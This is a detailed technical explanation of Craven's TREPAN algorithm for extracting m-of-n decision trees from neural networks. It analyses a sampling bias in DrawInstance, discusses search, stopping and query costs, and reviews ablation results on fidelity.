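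A joint model, which estimates the features together, would represent such links directly.

### Turning a path into an input

A query instance for a node must pass or fail each test between the root and that node in the right way. Single-feature tests are easy to satisfy because each simply restricts one feature's distribution. An m-of-n test can usually be satisfied in several ways, so TREPAN has to choose which of its conditions to make true. Craven calls the procedure DrawInstance, and it works like this:

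1. Take each feature's distribution from the node's instance model and restrict it to the values that the single-feature tests on the path allow.
2. Rewrite each m-of-n test on the path as a requirement that at least k conditions hold. If the path takes the "pass" branch, k is m. If it takes the "fail" branch, negate all the conditions and set k to n − m + 1.
3. For each of these requirements, calculate how probable each condition is under the current distributions. Pick one condition with a chance proportional to its probability, and restrict its feature so that the condition holds. Repeat until k conditions are certain to hold.
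4. Draw a value for every feature independently from its restricted distribution.

For example, an input fails the test 2-of-{a, not b, c} if at least 3 − 2 + 1 = 2 of the conditions "not a", "b" and "not c" hold. For a threshold on a continuous feature, the probability in step 3 is the area under the bell curves on the correct side of the threshold, divided by their total area within the feature's permitted range. In Craven's pseudocode, the random choice can be a condition that already holds. Choosing such a condition changes nothing, so a program can save time by excluding these conditions from the choice.

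Craven illustrates the procedure with two features. Under the model, x₁ is uniform between 0 and 1, and x₂ is true half the time. The path requires x₁ > 0.4 and a pass on the test 1-of-{x₁ < 0.6, x₂ = true}. The single-feature test restricts x₁ to values between 0.4 and 1. Within that range x₁ < 0.6 has probability 1/3, while x₂ = true has probability 1/2. DrawInstance therefore chooses between them with probabilities

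(1/3) / (1/3 + 1/2) = 2/5 for x₁ < 0.6

(1/2) / (1/3 + 1/2) = 3/5 for x₂ = true

In Craven's example run it chooses x₂ = true. Then x₁ can be anywhere above 0.4, and the program happens to draw 0.65.

### A bias towards inputs that meet many conditions

Craven says the query instances follow the joint distribution of the features given that the constraints hold. This is true of the model's distribution if the path contains only single-feature tests, but a calculation that is not in the thesis shows that it generally isn't true for m-of-n tests.

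In Craven's example, DrawInstance makes x₁ < 0.6 true on 2/5 of its draws, and x₂ is also true by chance in half of those. It makes x₂ true on the other 3/5, and x₁ < 0.6 also holds in a third of those. Both conditions therefore hold in (2/5)(1/2) + (3/5)(1/3) = 40% of the query instances. Both conditions hold with probability 1/6 and at least one holds with probability 2/3, so the share under the exact conditional distribution would be (1/6)/(2/3) = 25%.

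| Conditions that hold | Exact conditional distribution | DrawInstance |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 25% | 40% |
| Only x₁ < 0.6 | 25% | 20% |
| Only x₂ = true | 50% | 40% |

The bias arises because DrawInstance can produce an input that meets both conditions in two ways. Take any 1-of-n test whose conditions concern different features. Let pᵢ be the probability of condition i, let S be the sum of these probabilities, and let f(x) be the probability of an input x before the test applies. If x meets condition i, DrawInstance picks that condition and then produces x with probability

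(pᵢ/S) × (f(x)/pᵢ) = f(x)/S

If x meets L of the conditions, there are L such routes, so the total probability of drawing x is L f(x)/S. DrawInstance therefore weights each input by the number of conditions it meets, whereas the exact conditional distribution would make the probability proportional to f(x) alone.

A well-known method for estimating how often a logical formula is true uses the same kind of draw but corrects for the weighting. Burkhardt, Harris and Schmitt (2026), in *Scalable Algorithms for Approximate DNF Model Counting*, describe it for formulas made of "and" clauses joined by "or". The method picks a clause in proportion to its probability, makes it true, draws the remaining variables, and counts the number of clauses that hold, L. It then averages 1/L over many draws and multiplies the average by the sum of the clause probabilities. In Craven's example the average of 1/L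 is 0.4 × 1/2 + 0.6 × 1 = 0.8. Multiplying by 5/6 gives 2/3, the correct probability of passing the test.

The bias can be much larger when m is greater than one. If all n conditions are equally probable and concern different features, DrawInstance weights an input by the number of ways to choose m conditions from the L that it satisfies. For a 5-of-10 test on independent features, each true half the time, the result is as follows.

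| Conditions that hold | Exact conditional distribution | DrawInstance |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 39.5% | 3.1% |
| 6 | 32.9% | 15.6% |
| 7 | 18.8% | 31.3% |
| 8 | 7.1% | 31.3% |
| 9 | 1.6% | 15.6% |
| 10 | 0.2% | 3.1% |

Inputs that only just pass the test should make up about 40% of the sample, but they make up 3%. These inputs could be important because, if the test only roughly approximates the network, the network's predicted class may well change somewhere near the threshold. This bias doesn't arise when inputs pass an n-of-n test or fail a 1-of-n test, because passing the first requires every condition to be true and failing the second requires every condition to be false.

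Local models can make the bias worse. Suppose a and b are independent, each is true half the time, and the path requires inputs to pass the test 1-of-{a, b}. Among the real inputs that pass, both features are true in a third, and each is true in two thirds. If some other feature differs enough for TREPAN to adopt a local model, the marginals of a and b rise to two thirds, and DrawInstance then applies the test again. The table gives the share of query instances in which both are true.

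| Marginals of a and b | Exact conditioning | DrawInstance |
|---|---|---|
| Ancestor's model (1/2 each) | 33% | 50% |
| Local model (2/3 each) | 50% | 67% |

Only exact conditioning with the ancestor's model gives the true share. For these two features, TREPAN could avoid the double counting by keeping the ancestor's frequencies.

### Sampling without the bias

The simplest correction is rejection sampling. The program applies the single-feature tests, draws every feature independently, and keeps the input only if it satisfies the m-of-n tests on the path. In Craven's example two thirds of the draws pass, so each query instance takes 1.5 draws on average. Rejected inputs take little computation because the program can check them against the tree without submitting them to the network. The method becomes slow when draws rarely pass one of the tests.

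For 1-of-n tests, one can also correct DrawInstance itself. Karger (2002), in *Homework 11 Solutions*, for a course on randomised algorithms, proves that a sampler of this kind becomes exact if it keeps each draw with probability 1/c, where c is the number of clauses that hold, and otherwise starts again. In Craven's example, this keeps every draw in which only one condition holds and half of those in which both hold, which gives the correct shares of 25%, 25% and 50%. The two corrections are slow in different situations, as these average numbers of draws per query instance show.

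| Test | Rejection sampling | Corrected DrawInstance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 conditions, each with probability 1% | 20.4 | 1.02 |
| 1 of 10 conditions, each with probability 50% | 1.001 | 5.0 |

A third option works for any m and never discards a draw, provided the conditions concern different features. *A simple Markov chain for independent Bernoulli variables conditioned on their sum* (2020) includes a method for sampling independent yes-or-no variables when their total is known. Let q(i, j) be the probability that exactly i of the conditions from number j onwards hold. A program can fill in a table of these values from the last condition backwards, using

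q(i, j) = pⱼ q(i − 1, j + 1) + (1 − pⱼ) q(i, j + 1)

To use this for an m-of-n test, the program first picks how many conditions will hold, choosing each number i from m to n with probability proportional to q(i, 1). It then goes through the conditions in order. If i conditions still have to hold when it reaches condition j, it makes that condition true with probability pⱼ q(i − 1, j + 1)/q(i, j). Finally, it draws each feature from the values that make its condition true or false, as chosen. The work grows only with the square of the number of conditions, so even a test with nine conditions takes little computation.

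Even exact sampling from the model doesn't reproduce the real distribution of inputs, because the model treats the features as independent. DrawInstance's bias could even help when conditions tend to occur together. In the example where ten features are always equal, every real input that passes a 5-of-10 test meets all ten conditions. Exact sampling from the root's marginals produces such an input 0.2% of the time and DrawInstance 3.1% of the time, so DrawInstance is slightly closer to the real distribution. Craven did not measure how the bias affects the trees. I would still use an exact sampler, because it is easy to program and removes one possible source of error when a tree turns out badly.

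### Why a feature can appear in only one m-of-n test per path

TREPAN doesn't allow two m-of-n tests on the same path to use the same feature. Without this rule, DrawInstance could satisfy one test in a way that makes a later one impossible. Suppose an input has to pass all of these:

- 1-of-{a, b}
- 1-of-{not a, b}
- 1-of-{not a, not b}

If DrawInstance satisfies the first test by making a true, it has to make b true to satisfy the second, and then it cannot satisfy the third. Making a false and b true would satisfy all three, but to reach that solution DrawInstance would have to go back and change its earlier choice.

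With three conditions per test and many shared features, this problem becomes NP-hard, and TREPAN would have to solve it for each of thousands of query instances. If the tests share no features, TREPAN can deal with them one at a time, which also reduces the number of draws that rejection sampling needs. Suppose a path has three m-of-n tests and a random draw passes each with probability 10%. Drawing all the features together takes 1,000 attempts on average to satisfy the three tests, while drawing each test's features separately takes an average of ten attempts per test.

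Craven and Shavlik state the rule only for "disjunctive splits", so a feature in an m-of-n test may still appear in ordinary single-feature tests on the same path. Single-feature tests cause no difficulty because DrawInstance applies them first, wherever they are on the path. Craven also says the rule makes the tree easier to read, since the reader doesn't have to work out how several m-of-n tests on the same feature interact.

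The rule limits the trees that TREPAN can grow. The promoter trees average about nine conditions per node, so a path with six tests could use up 54 of the 57 DNA positions if no test listed the same position twice. Further m-of-n tests on that path could then use only the remaining three positions, even if the network's classification still depended on combinations of the others.

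## Labelling, splitting and stopping

TREPAN uses its artificial inputs to label each node, decide which node to expand next and choose the test at that node. It first replaces the true class of every training example with the class the network predicts. For example, a patient with heart disease whom the network classifies as healthy is relabelled "no disease".

### From a new node to a leaf or a split

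This is the algorithm as Craven's thesis describes it, in slightly simplified form:

```
label every training example with the network
create the root, fill its sample and label it
put the root in the queue
while the queue is not empty and the tree is below the size limit:
    N = the queued node with the highest reach × (1 − fidelity)
    T = the best m-of-n test for N, judged on N's whole sample
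    for each outcome t of T:
        C = a new child of N
        constraints(C) = constraints(N) plus "T has outcome t"
        real(C) = the training examples at N with outcome t
        model(C) = C's own marginals, or its ancestor's
        artificial(C) = (minimum sample − size of real(C)) inputs,
            drawn from model(C) under constraints(C)
            and labelled by the network
        label(C) = the commonest class in real(C) and artificial(C)
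        if C does not meet the stopping rule, put C in the queue
return the tree with the highest validation fidelity, simplified
```

Suppose 31 patients reach a new node in a heart-disease tree and the network classifies 20 of them as "disease". With a minimum sample of 10,000, TREPAN draws 9,969 artificial patients who would reach the same node and has the network classify them. If the network classifies 7,000 of the 10,000 as "disease", that becomes the node's label, with an estimated fidelity of 70%. The 31 real patients make up only 0.3% of the sample, so the label would be the same even if the network had classified all of them as "no disease".

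When TREPAN splits a node, it passes the real examples down to the children but discards the artificial ones and draws new ones. Reusing the old ones would save queries, but it would make the children look purer than they are, because TREPAN chose the test for how well it separated the classes in that sample.

### Which node to expand first

Most tree-growing programs finish one branch before starting the next. The order makes no difference to them, because they split every node until some local condition tells them to stop. TREPAN has a limit on the number of nodes, so it expands the most promising node first. It ranks the waiting nodes by

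f(N) = reach(N) × (1 − fidelity(N))

Here reach(N) is the estimated share of all inputs that arrive at node N, and fidelity(N) is the share of those inputs for which the node's label matches the network's class. Take a tree with three waiting nodes:

| Node | Reach | Fidelity | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.05 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.09 |
| C | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.08 |

TREPAN expands B, although A receives more inputs and C has a lower fidelity. The priorities add up to 0.22, which is the share of inputs that the tree currently classifies differently from the network. Suppose the test at B sends two thirds of its inputs to a child with 95% fidelity and one third to a child with 80% fidelity. The children's priorities are 0.20 × 0.05 = 0.01 and 0.10 × 0.20 = 0.02, so the tree's estimated fidelity rises from 78% to 84%, and TREPAN then expands C.

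A node's priority is the most the tree could gain from expanding it, but the actual gain may be much smaller. If no available test separates the classes at C, an even split produces two children with a priority of 0.04 each. Both then rank below A, so TREPAN doesn't keep adding nodes to a region where they don't help.

The estimates of reach depend on the instance model, because nearly all the inputs are artificial. In the hospital where 20% of patients are children and 30% are retired adults, a split on childhood leaves 196 adults out of 245 patients. Retired patients make up 37.5% of these adults, compared with 30% of all patients, but the chi-squared statistic is only about 2.8, so TREPAN keeps the root's marginals. If it then splits the adults on retirement, it estimates the reach of the retired branch as 0.8 × 0.3 = 24% instead of the true 30%, and ranks that branch lower than it should.

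Craven compared best-first growth with a version that adds a whole level of the tree at a time. On all six of his classification problems, the two methods produced trees of similar fidelity at similar sizes. Best-first growth has the practical advantage of letting the user stop at any number of nodes, whereas complete levels allow only 1, 3, 7, 15 or 31.

### Searching for an m-of-n test

There are far too many m-of-n tests to try them all, so TREPAN builds one up from a single condition. It first finds the single-feature test with the highest information gain and uses it as a seed. The search then extends the test with two operators, which Craven took from Murphy and Pazzani's tree-growing program ID2-of-3:

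- Add a condition and keep m the same, which makes the test easier to pass. For example, 2-of-{a, b} becomes 2-of-{a, b, c}.
- Add a condition and increase m by one, which makes the test harder to pass. For example, 2-of-{a, b} becomes 3-of-{a, b, c}.

Suppose the network returns "yes" when at least two of three features are true, and each feature is true half the time, independently of the others. The seed x₁ gains 0.19 bits. The first operator turns it into 1-of-{x₁, x₂}, which gains 0.31 bits. The second turns that into 2-of-{x₁, x₂, x₃}, which separates the classes perfectly and gains one bit.

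TREPAN keeps the best two tests found so far (a beam of width two) and tries every extension of both. An extension replaces the worse of the two if it has a higher gain. The search ends when a full round brings no improvement. TREPAN then goes through the best test's conditions in the order it added them and removes any it can drop without reducing the gain, either keeping m the same or lowering it by one.

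Craven justifies the beam by arguing that hill climbing, which keeps only one current test, might start from the wrong form of a condition. In his example, the network returns "yes" for 2-of-{not x₁, not x₂, not x₃}. The seeds "x₁" and "not x₁" have equal gain, and he argues that a search starting from "x₁" would miss the target. But 2-of-{x₁, x₂, x₃} fails exactly when the target passes, so it divides the inputs in the same way, and the previous example shows that hill climbing can reach it. Failing any m-of-n test amounts to passing one on the negated conditions, so the two seeds lead to mirror-image searches as long as every condition is also available in negated form. A second test in the beam can still help if it starts out slightly worse but improves more later.

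With thousands of inputs, almost any extra condition may raise the gain a little. TREPAN therefore accepts an extension only if a chi-squared test at the 0.05 level shows that it divides the inputs significantly differently from the test it extends. Assuming that the check applies the formula from the previous section to the numbers that pass and fail, an extension of a test that half the inputs pass has to move about 55 of 1,000 inputs (5.5%) between the two groups, or about 173 of 10,000 (1.7%). A larger minimum sample therefore also allows conditions that affect a smaller share of the inputs.

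Craven tried removing these components from ID2-of-3+, his improved version of ID2-of-3, which learns m-of-n trees directly from data. Without the chi-squared check, the trees listed more conditions on all six problems (56 instead of 37 on the heart data) and were less accurate on four. Replacing the beam with hill climbing made less difference. Accuracy fell slightly on five problems, but never significantly, and rose significantly on the sixth, diagnosing telephone faults. A simpler version of TREPAN could reasonably drop the beam but should keep the check.

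### Thresholds come from real examples

For a feature with several discrete values, each value gives a candidate condition, such as "colour is red". For a continuous feature, the candidates are thresholds. According to Craven's text, TREPAN sorts the values of the training examples that reach the node and takes the midpoint between neighbouring values only where the network gives the two examples different classes. The artificial inputs therefore help TREPAN choose among the thresholds but don't add any.

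Suppose eight real patients reach a node:

| Cholesterol | 180 | 195 | 210 | 230 | 240 | 260 | 275 | 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network's class | no | no | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |

The only candidate threshold for cholesterol is 220. If the network's answer changes at 212, the 9,992 artificial patients at the node can show this quite precisely, but TREPAN cannot split there. A split at 220 puts every input between 212 and 220 on the wrong side. The next split can't correct this with another threshold, because all three real patients in the lower branch have the class "no", which leaves no candidate thresholds for cholesterol or any other continuous feature.

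TREPAN considers only midpoints between different classes because Fayyad and Irani proved in 1992 that one of these always maximises information gain. However, that result applies to thresholds and gains computed from the same examples. Here the thresholds come from eight patients and the gains from 10,000, so the best threshold for the full sample may not be among the candidates.

Craven's pseudocode is less clear than his text on this point, because it passes the real and artificial inputs together to the routine that creates the candidates. Anyone reimplementing TREPAN can avoid the limitation by adding, say, 100 thresholds spaced evenly through the sorted values of the whole sample.

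### When a node becomes a leaf

TREPAN stops at a node when it is confident that the network gives nearly all the inputs there the same class. Let p be the true share of the commonest class, p̂ its share in a sample of n inputs, and z the cut-off of the normal distribution for the chosen significance level. Craven uses a standard lower confidence limit for p:

(p̂ + z²/2n − z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

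If every input in the sample has the same class, p̂ = 1. The square root is then z/2n, so the second and third terms of the numerator cancel and the limit becomes

1 / (1 + z²/n) = n / (n + z²)

The rule requires this limit to be at least 1 − ε, where ε is the share of exceptions that the user will tolerate. Solving for n gives

n = z²(1 − ε)/ε

With ε = 0.05, this is 2.706 × 19 ≈ 52 inputs at the 5% level (z = 1.645) and 5.412 × 19 ≈ 103 at the 1% level (z = 2.326). The formula relies on a normal approximation. The exact numbers are 59 and 90, the smallest n for which 0.95ⁿ falls below each significance level, so the approximation gives slightly too few inputs at 5% and too many at 1%.

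If a node has fewer inputs than the rule requires and they all have the same label, TREPAN draws more until it reaches the required number or finds an input with a different label. If it finds one, the node isn't pure and TREPAN puts the node in the queue.

The thesis's minimum sample makes the formula almost irrelevant, because each node already has 10,000 inputs when TREPAN applies the rule, and all of them must share a class. If 1% of the inputs in a region are exceptions, the region would have a 59% chance of passing a check on 52 inputs, but would almost never pass one on 10,000. Nearly pure nodes therefore stay in the queue, at the back because their priority is low, and the tree usually grows until it reaches the size limit.

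### Choosing the final tree

TREPAN adds one internal node at a time, which produces a series of trees, each an extension of the one before. Craven held back a tenth of the training data, measured every tree's fidelity on it, and kept the best tree. For the heart data, this validation set has only about 27 patients, so each disagreement with the network lowers the measured fidelity by 3.7 percentage points. A tree with a true fidelity of 96% would typically disagree with the network on about one patient, but could easily disagree on two or three by chance. Ties between trees of different sizes must also be common, and the smaller tree is then the natural choice because it is easier to read.

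Finally, TREPAN simplifies the tree by working up from the leaves and replacing a subtree with a single leaf if all the subtree's leaves have the same label. Such subtrees arise because a test can have positive information gain without changing any labels. For example, if 70% of the inputs at a node are "yes", an even split might give children with 85% and 55% "yes". Both children are labelled "yes", so removing the test doesn't change how the tree classifies any input.

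C4.5 and CART, another standard tree-growing program, grow trees too large and then cut them back more aggressively. This protects them from stopping just before a useful split. Craven found no sign of this problem in TREPAN and suggested that m-of-n tests make it less likely. The earlier network that returns "yes" when exactly one of a and b is true partly supports his suggestion. Neither feature has any gain alone, but 1-of-{a, b} gains 0.31 bits. The search finds this test if it starts from a or b, but it may well start from an irrelevant feature when all the single-feature gains are close to zero.

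### How many queries the heart data need

With 31 internal nodes and 32 leaves, the largest tree that Craven allowed has 63 nodes. Each of them gets its own sample of 10,000. If the tree is complete and every split is even, the 245 patients and the queries are distributed like this:

| Depth | Nodes | Real patients per node | Artificial inputs per node | Queries at this depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
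| 0 | 1 | 245 | 9,755 | 9,755 |
| 1 | 2 | 123 | 9,877 | 19,755 |
| 2 | 4 | 61 | 9,939 | 39,755 |
| 3 | 8 | 31 | 9,969 | 79,755 |
| 4 | 16 | 15 | 9,985 | 159,755 |
| 5 | 32 | 8 | 9,992 | 319,755 |

The total is 628,530 queries. Labelling the training and validation examples adds fewer than 300. Each of the deepest leaves has only about eight real patients, so its label depends almost entirely on the instance model. Returning a smaller tree doesn't save any queries, since TREPAN chooses it only after growing the larger ones. The heart trees that Craven reported had 10.7 internal nodes on average.

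Half the queries go to the 32 nodes at the bottom, which never need a test. A program could use fewer queries by drawing 1,000 inputs for each new node, which is enough for a label and a rough priority, and drawing the other 9,000 only when it expands the node. This would reduce the total to about 340,000.

### Computational cost

For the heart networks, even 630,000 queries take little computation. Each network has about 267 weights and biases, so labelling a node's sample takes about 2.7 million multiplications. Choosing the node's test takes much longer. At the root, the five continuous features could have up to 1,220 thresholds in total. Each can be used in two directions, with two operators and two tests in the beam, giving nearly 10,000 candidate tests. Evaluating them all on 10,000 inputs takes about 100 million steps per round of the search.

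Craven derived a general bound for the cost of expanding a node. Let s be the size of the sample, k the number of features and v the largest number of values that any discrete feature has. Ignoring constant factors, evaluating one m-of-n test takes s·k·v steps, a round of the search considers s·k extensions, and there are at most k·v rounds. Multiplying these gives

s² k³ v²

This takes much more computation than drawing the inputs. Doubling the number of features can multiply the computation at a node by eight, and raising the minimum sample from 1,000 to 10,000 can multiply it by 100. If the thresholds come only from real examples, however, their number doesn't grow with the minimum sample, so the larger sample increases the computation only about tenfold.

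With a large oracle, however, labelling takes longer than growing the tree. Ozaki, Confalonieri and colleagues (2024), in *Extracting PAC Decision Trees from Black Box Binary Classifiers*, extracted trees from language models that filled in "he" or "she" in sentences about people's occupations. Labelling their samples of 124 to 546 sentences took roughly 85 to 510 seconds on a laptop, while growing the trees took negligible time. If the smallest sample took the shortest time and the largest took the longest, each label took 0.7 to 0.9 seconds. At that speed, TREPAN's 630,000 queries would take five to seven days.

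Ozaki and colleagues' algorithm, TREPAC, needs few labels because it draws one sample for the whole tree. It stops when no node is worth expanding, when the tree reaches its size limit, or when the tree misclassifies no more than a set number of the sampled inputs. They calculated the sample sizes from a PAC bound, aiming for 90% confidence that the tree's fidelity would be at least 80%. They considered adding TREPAN's sampling at each node but expected the analysis to be complex, since inputs drawn to fit a particular node no longer come from the original distribution.

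Their case study didn't really need a guarantee, because its template allows only 360 different sentences, fewer than the largest samples contained. The network could have labelled them all, which would have given the exact fidelity of any tree. Whenever there are few possible inputs, TREPAN could also store the network's answers and look up repeated queries instead of sending them to the network again.

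### Two versions of TREPAN

The 1996 conference paper describes a simpler algorithm than the thesis, and the name TREPAN can refer to either.

| | Conference paper | Thesis |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum sample | 1,000, for choosing a test | 10,000, for choosing a test or a label |
| Score for a test | Gain ratio | Information gain |
| Search for m-of-n tests | Hill climbing | Beam of width two, with chi-squared check |
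| Significance level of the stopping rule | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| Largest tree | 15 internal nodes | 31 internal nodes |
| Choice of final tree | The tree as grown | Highest validation fidelity |

The conference version needs far fewer queries, about 15,000 at most on the heart data, because it tops up the sample only at the 15 nodes that get a test and makes a brief purity check at the others. Craven and Shavlik also worded its stopping rule differently. TREPAN was to keep querying until it had established with confidence that a node was nearly pure, which would never happen at a node with an even mix of classes. The thesis version solves this by ending the check at the first exception.

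Gain ratio and information gain can produce different trees even though all the tests have two outcomes. Gain ratio divides the gain by the information in the split itself, which is one bit for an even split and less for an uneven one. Suppose half the inputs at a node are "yes" and half are "no". One test divides the inputs in half, with 75% "yes" on one side and 25% on the other. Another picks out 10% of the inputs, all of them "yes". The even split has the higher gain (0.19 against 0.11 bits), but the uneven one has the higher gain ratio (0.23 against 0.19). A tree with only the chosen test would have 75% fidelity under information gain and 60% under gain ratio. Information gain seems the better choice for a tree with few nodes.

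The thesis version produced more faithful trees on all four data sets that the two experiments share, by 0.9 to 3.4 percentage points. Its trees also had more conditions on all four, with the largest increase in the promoter trees, from 23.8 to 105.5. Too many settings changed at once to tell which was responsible. In a later experiment on a network that predicts exchange rates, Craven tried minimum samples of 1,000, 5,000 and 10,000 with beam widths of two, five and ten, and kept the tree with the highest validation fidelity.

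Later descriptions don't always distinguish the versions. *A Survey on the Explainability of Supervised Machine Learning* (2020) describes the conference paper's hill climbing and gain ratio and says that TREPAN is limited to two classes. But Craven's thesis includes trees for a five-class pronunciation task and a three-class telephone-fault task.

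## Whether synthetic queries raised fidelity on held-out data

On average, the trees that TREPAN extracted agreed with their networks on 86% to 97% of test examples. This table gives the fidelity of both versions in per cent.

| Data set | What the network predicts | Conference paper | Thesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart | Whether a patient has heart disease | 94.1 | 96.0 |
| Promoters | Whether a DNA sequence is a promoter | 85.7 | 89.1 |
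| Protein coding | Whether a DNA sequence codes for a protein | 92.4 | 94.1 |
| Voting | The party of a US House member, from 15 votes | 95.9 | 96.8 |
| NETtalk | Stress in the pronunciation of English words | – | 91.0 |
| Telephone | The type of fault on a local line | – | 89.3 |

Craven used ten-fold cross-validation for every data set except protein coding, where he used four folds and kept sequences from similar genes together. For the telephone data, the oracle was an ensemble of twenty networks with about 10,800 weights and biases in total.

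The larger minimum sample is only one possible reason for the higher fidelity figures in the thesis, because several other settings changed too. On the promoter data, where fidelity rose most, the average tree grew only from 9.2 to 11.7 internal nodes, but the number of conditions per node rose from 2.6 to 9. The wider beam search could have produced these longer tests, but so could the larger sample, because smaller improvements pass the chi-squared check when there are more inputs.

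Some of the increases are also small. The increase of 1.9 percentage points on the heart data is equivalent to about six of the 303 patients, and the increase of 0.9 points on the voting data is equivalent to about four of the 435 members.

### Accuracy compared with ordinary trees

Craven also compared TREPAN's accuracy with the accuracy of C4.5 and ID2-of-3, which are trained on the true classes without using the network. Where a cell has two figures, the first is from the conference paper and the second is from the thesis, which used the improved ID2-of-3+.

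| Data set | Network | TREPAN | C4.5 | ID2-of-3 or ID2-of-3+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart | 84.5 | 81.8 / 83.2 | 71.0 / 74.6 | 74.6 / 76.2 |
| Promoters | 90.6 | 87.6 / 87.4 | 84.4 / 85.0 | 83.5 / 82.7 |
| Protein coding | 94.1 | 91.4 / 93.1 | 90.3 / 90.4 | 90.9 / 91.9 |
| Voting | 92.2 | 90.8 / 91.3 | 89.2 / 89.7 | 87.8 / 90.8 |
| NETtalk | 87.2 | 83.9 | 80.9 | 85.3 |
| Telephone | 65.3 | 63.3 | 60.7 | 60.4 |

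Craven and Shavlik found TREPAN's advantage over both programs statistically significant on every data set except promoters. In Craven's thesis, the advantage over both was significant on the heart, protein-coding and telephone data. On NETtalk, ID2-of-3+ was significantly more accurate than TREPAN, which Craven attributes largely to TREPAN's size limit. The ID2-of-3+ trees averaged 137 internal nodes and TREPAN's averaged 26.

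These comparisons don't isolate the effect of the queries. Even ID2-of-3+, which uses m-of-n tests as TREPAN does, learns from the true classes instead of the network's predictions. Craven also chose problems on which networks were more accurate than ordinary trees, since there is little reason to extract a tree otherwise. On such problems, any sufficiently faithful tree must be more accurate than C4.5's. For example, the network is right on 84.5% of heart patients, so a tree that agrees with it on 96.0% of them must be right on at least 80.5%, however the program obtained that fidelity.

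Craven ran a further experiment on a network that Weigend and colleagues had trained to predict the dollar–mark exchange rate. The network used only 20 of the 69 available features, so TREPAN might have benefited simply from ignoring the rest. To control for this, Craven also ran the ordinary programs, C4.5 and ID2-of-3+, on those 20 features alone. C4.5's accuracy rose from 52.8% to 54.6%, and that of ID2-of-3+ fell from 59.3% to 57.4%. TREPAN's tree reached 60.6% and the network 61.6%. The test period had only 216 days, and none of the differences was significant at the 0.05 level.

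The exchange-rate tree had a fidelity of only about 80%, compared with about 90% for a tree from an elevator-control network. The exchange-rate tree's first node alone achieved nearly all of its fidelity. Craven attributes the lower fidelity to the network's many predictions close to zero, where a tiny change turns "up" into "down". Simulated trading on the tree's predictions made about as much profit as trading on the network's, so the tree probably matched the network better on larger predicted movements than on small ones.

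### Removing or replacing the queries

Better evidence comes from Craven's ablations, which he calls lesion experiments, in which he removed or changed one component of TREPAN and measured the effect. He grew trees of up to 31 internal nodes on the six classification problems and measured their test fidelity after each new node, so he could compare trees with the same number of nodes.

In one ablation, restricting TREPAN to single-feature tests lowered its trees' fidelity for the same number of nodes on most of the problems. On the promoter data, a tree with a single m-of-n test was more faithful than much larger trees of single-feature tests. Part of TREPAN's fidelity therefore comes from its m-of-n tests, though these put more conditions in each node.

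For the queries, Craven compared the full algorithm with three variants:

- One set of marginals for the whole tree, with no local models.
- Uniform sampling in place of the instance model.
- No artificial inputs at all, only the training examples with the network's labels.

Removing the local models made almost no difference on any of the six problems. The table shows the results of the other two changes. The numbers of examples are calculated from the data set sizes, assuming Craven didn't hold back a validation set in this experiment.

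| Data set | Real examples at the root | Artificial share of the root sample | Fidelity with uniform sampling | Fidelity without artificial inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart | 273 | 97% | Considerably lower | Lower |
| Promoters | 421 | 96% | Not markedly lower | Lower |
| NETtalk | 4,894 | 51% | Considerably lower | Lower |
| Protein coding | 15,000 | 0% | Not markedly lower | Similar |
| Voting | 392 | 96% | Not markedly lower | Similar |
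| Telephone | 2,417 | 76% | Dramatically lower | Higher |

Synthetic queries improved fidelity on three problems, made little difference on two and reduced it on one. Craven reports that leaving them out raised fidelity on the telephone data from 89.3% to over 95%, cutting disagreements between the tree and the ensemble by more than half.

### Where artificial inputs helped

On the heart and promoter data, the trees trained without artificial inputs often became less faithful as they grew, and their training examples ran out before they reached 31 nodes. They probably became less faithful because they had too few examples. With 57 DNA positions and four letters, the promoter data offer 228 single-feature conditions, and some of them will separate a handful of examples by chance. Ordinary trees can also get worse by fitting errors in the class labels, but here the labels came from the network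 and were correct by definition.

Removing the artificial inputs also makes the chi-squared check stricter, which could explain some of the loss. If the check works as described in the previous section, an extension at the root of a heart tree has to move about 28 of 273 patients (10%) between the two groups, compared with 1.7% of a sample of 10,000. A version designed to work without queries might use a looser check and prune its trees. Queries may therefore add more to TREPAN as Craven built it than they would to a program tuned for small samples.

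NETtalk has many more training examples, but its trees were also consistently less faithful without queries. Their fidelity didn't fall as they grew, so they were probably less affected by chance patterns than the heart and promoter trees were.

For protein coding, Craven attributes the lack of a difference to the large training set. With 15,000 real examples at the root, TREPAN adds no artificial ones there. If the root splits evenly, each child gets 7,500 real examples and TREPAN adds 2,500 artificial ones. But the average tree in the main experiment had only nine internal nodes, and therefore ten leaves, with an average of about 1,500 real examples per leaf. That is usually enough to choose a label reliably without queries.

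Craven doesn't explain the voting result. A possible reason is that the trees already had about 97% fidelity, which left little to gain. It is more surprising that the artificial inputs did no harm, since members of a party tend to vote together but the model generates each vote independently. Perhaps the unrealistic voting records only made the tests more complicated, as in the earlier example of ten features that are always equal.

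### Why they hurt on the telephone data

Craven attributes the telephone result to misleading artificial inputs, because the instance model misses the many known dependencies among the features. This model generated about three quarters of the sample at the root. After five even splits, only about 76 real examples would remain at each node, and 99% of the sample would be artificial.

The uniform-sampling ablation supports this explanation. On the telephone data, fidelity on test examples was lowest with uniform sampling, higher with sampling from the marginals, and highest with only real examples, so fidelity improved as the inputs used to grow the tree became more realistic.

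But dependencies alone aren't enough to predict which data sets the artificial inputs will hurt. Votes depend on each other too, as do neighbouring letters in English words, yet the artificial inputs made little difference on the voting data and helped on NETtalk. The telephone data were also unusual in having 13 continuous features, more than any of the other five data sets, and an ensemble as the oracle. Craven suggested more sophisticated instance models for such problems but didn't check his explanation directly by testing one on the telephone data.

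The size of the improvement is also somewhat uncertain. The 89.3% is the average for trees that Craven selected with a validation set. He doesn't say how large the trees with more than 95% fidelity were, and he apparently took the 95% figure from the test-fidelity curve. Choosing a point on a test curve after seeing it tends to exaggerate the result a little, though probably by much less than six percentage points.

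### Uniform sampling and local models

Uniform sampling probably did badly on the heart data because it makes extreme values as common as ordinary ones. If cholesterol can range from 100 to 600, 60% of the artificial patients will have a value above 300. TREPAN then uses nodes to describe how the network classifies patients whom doctors seldom see.

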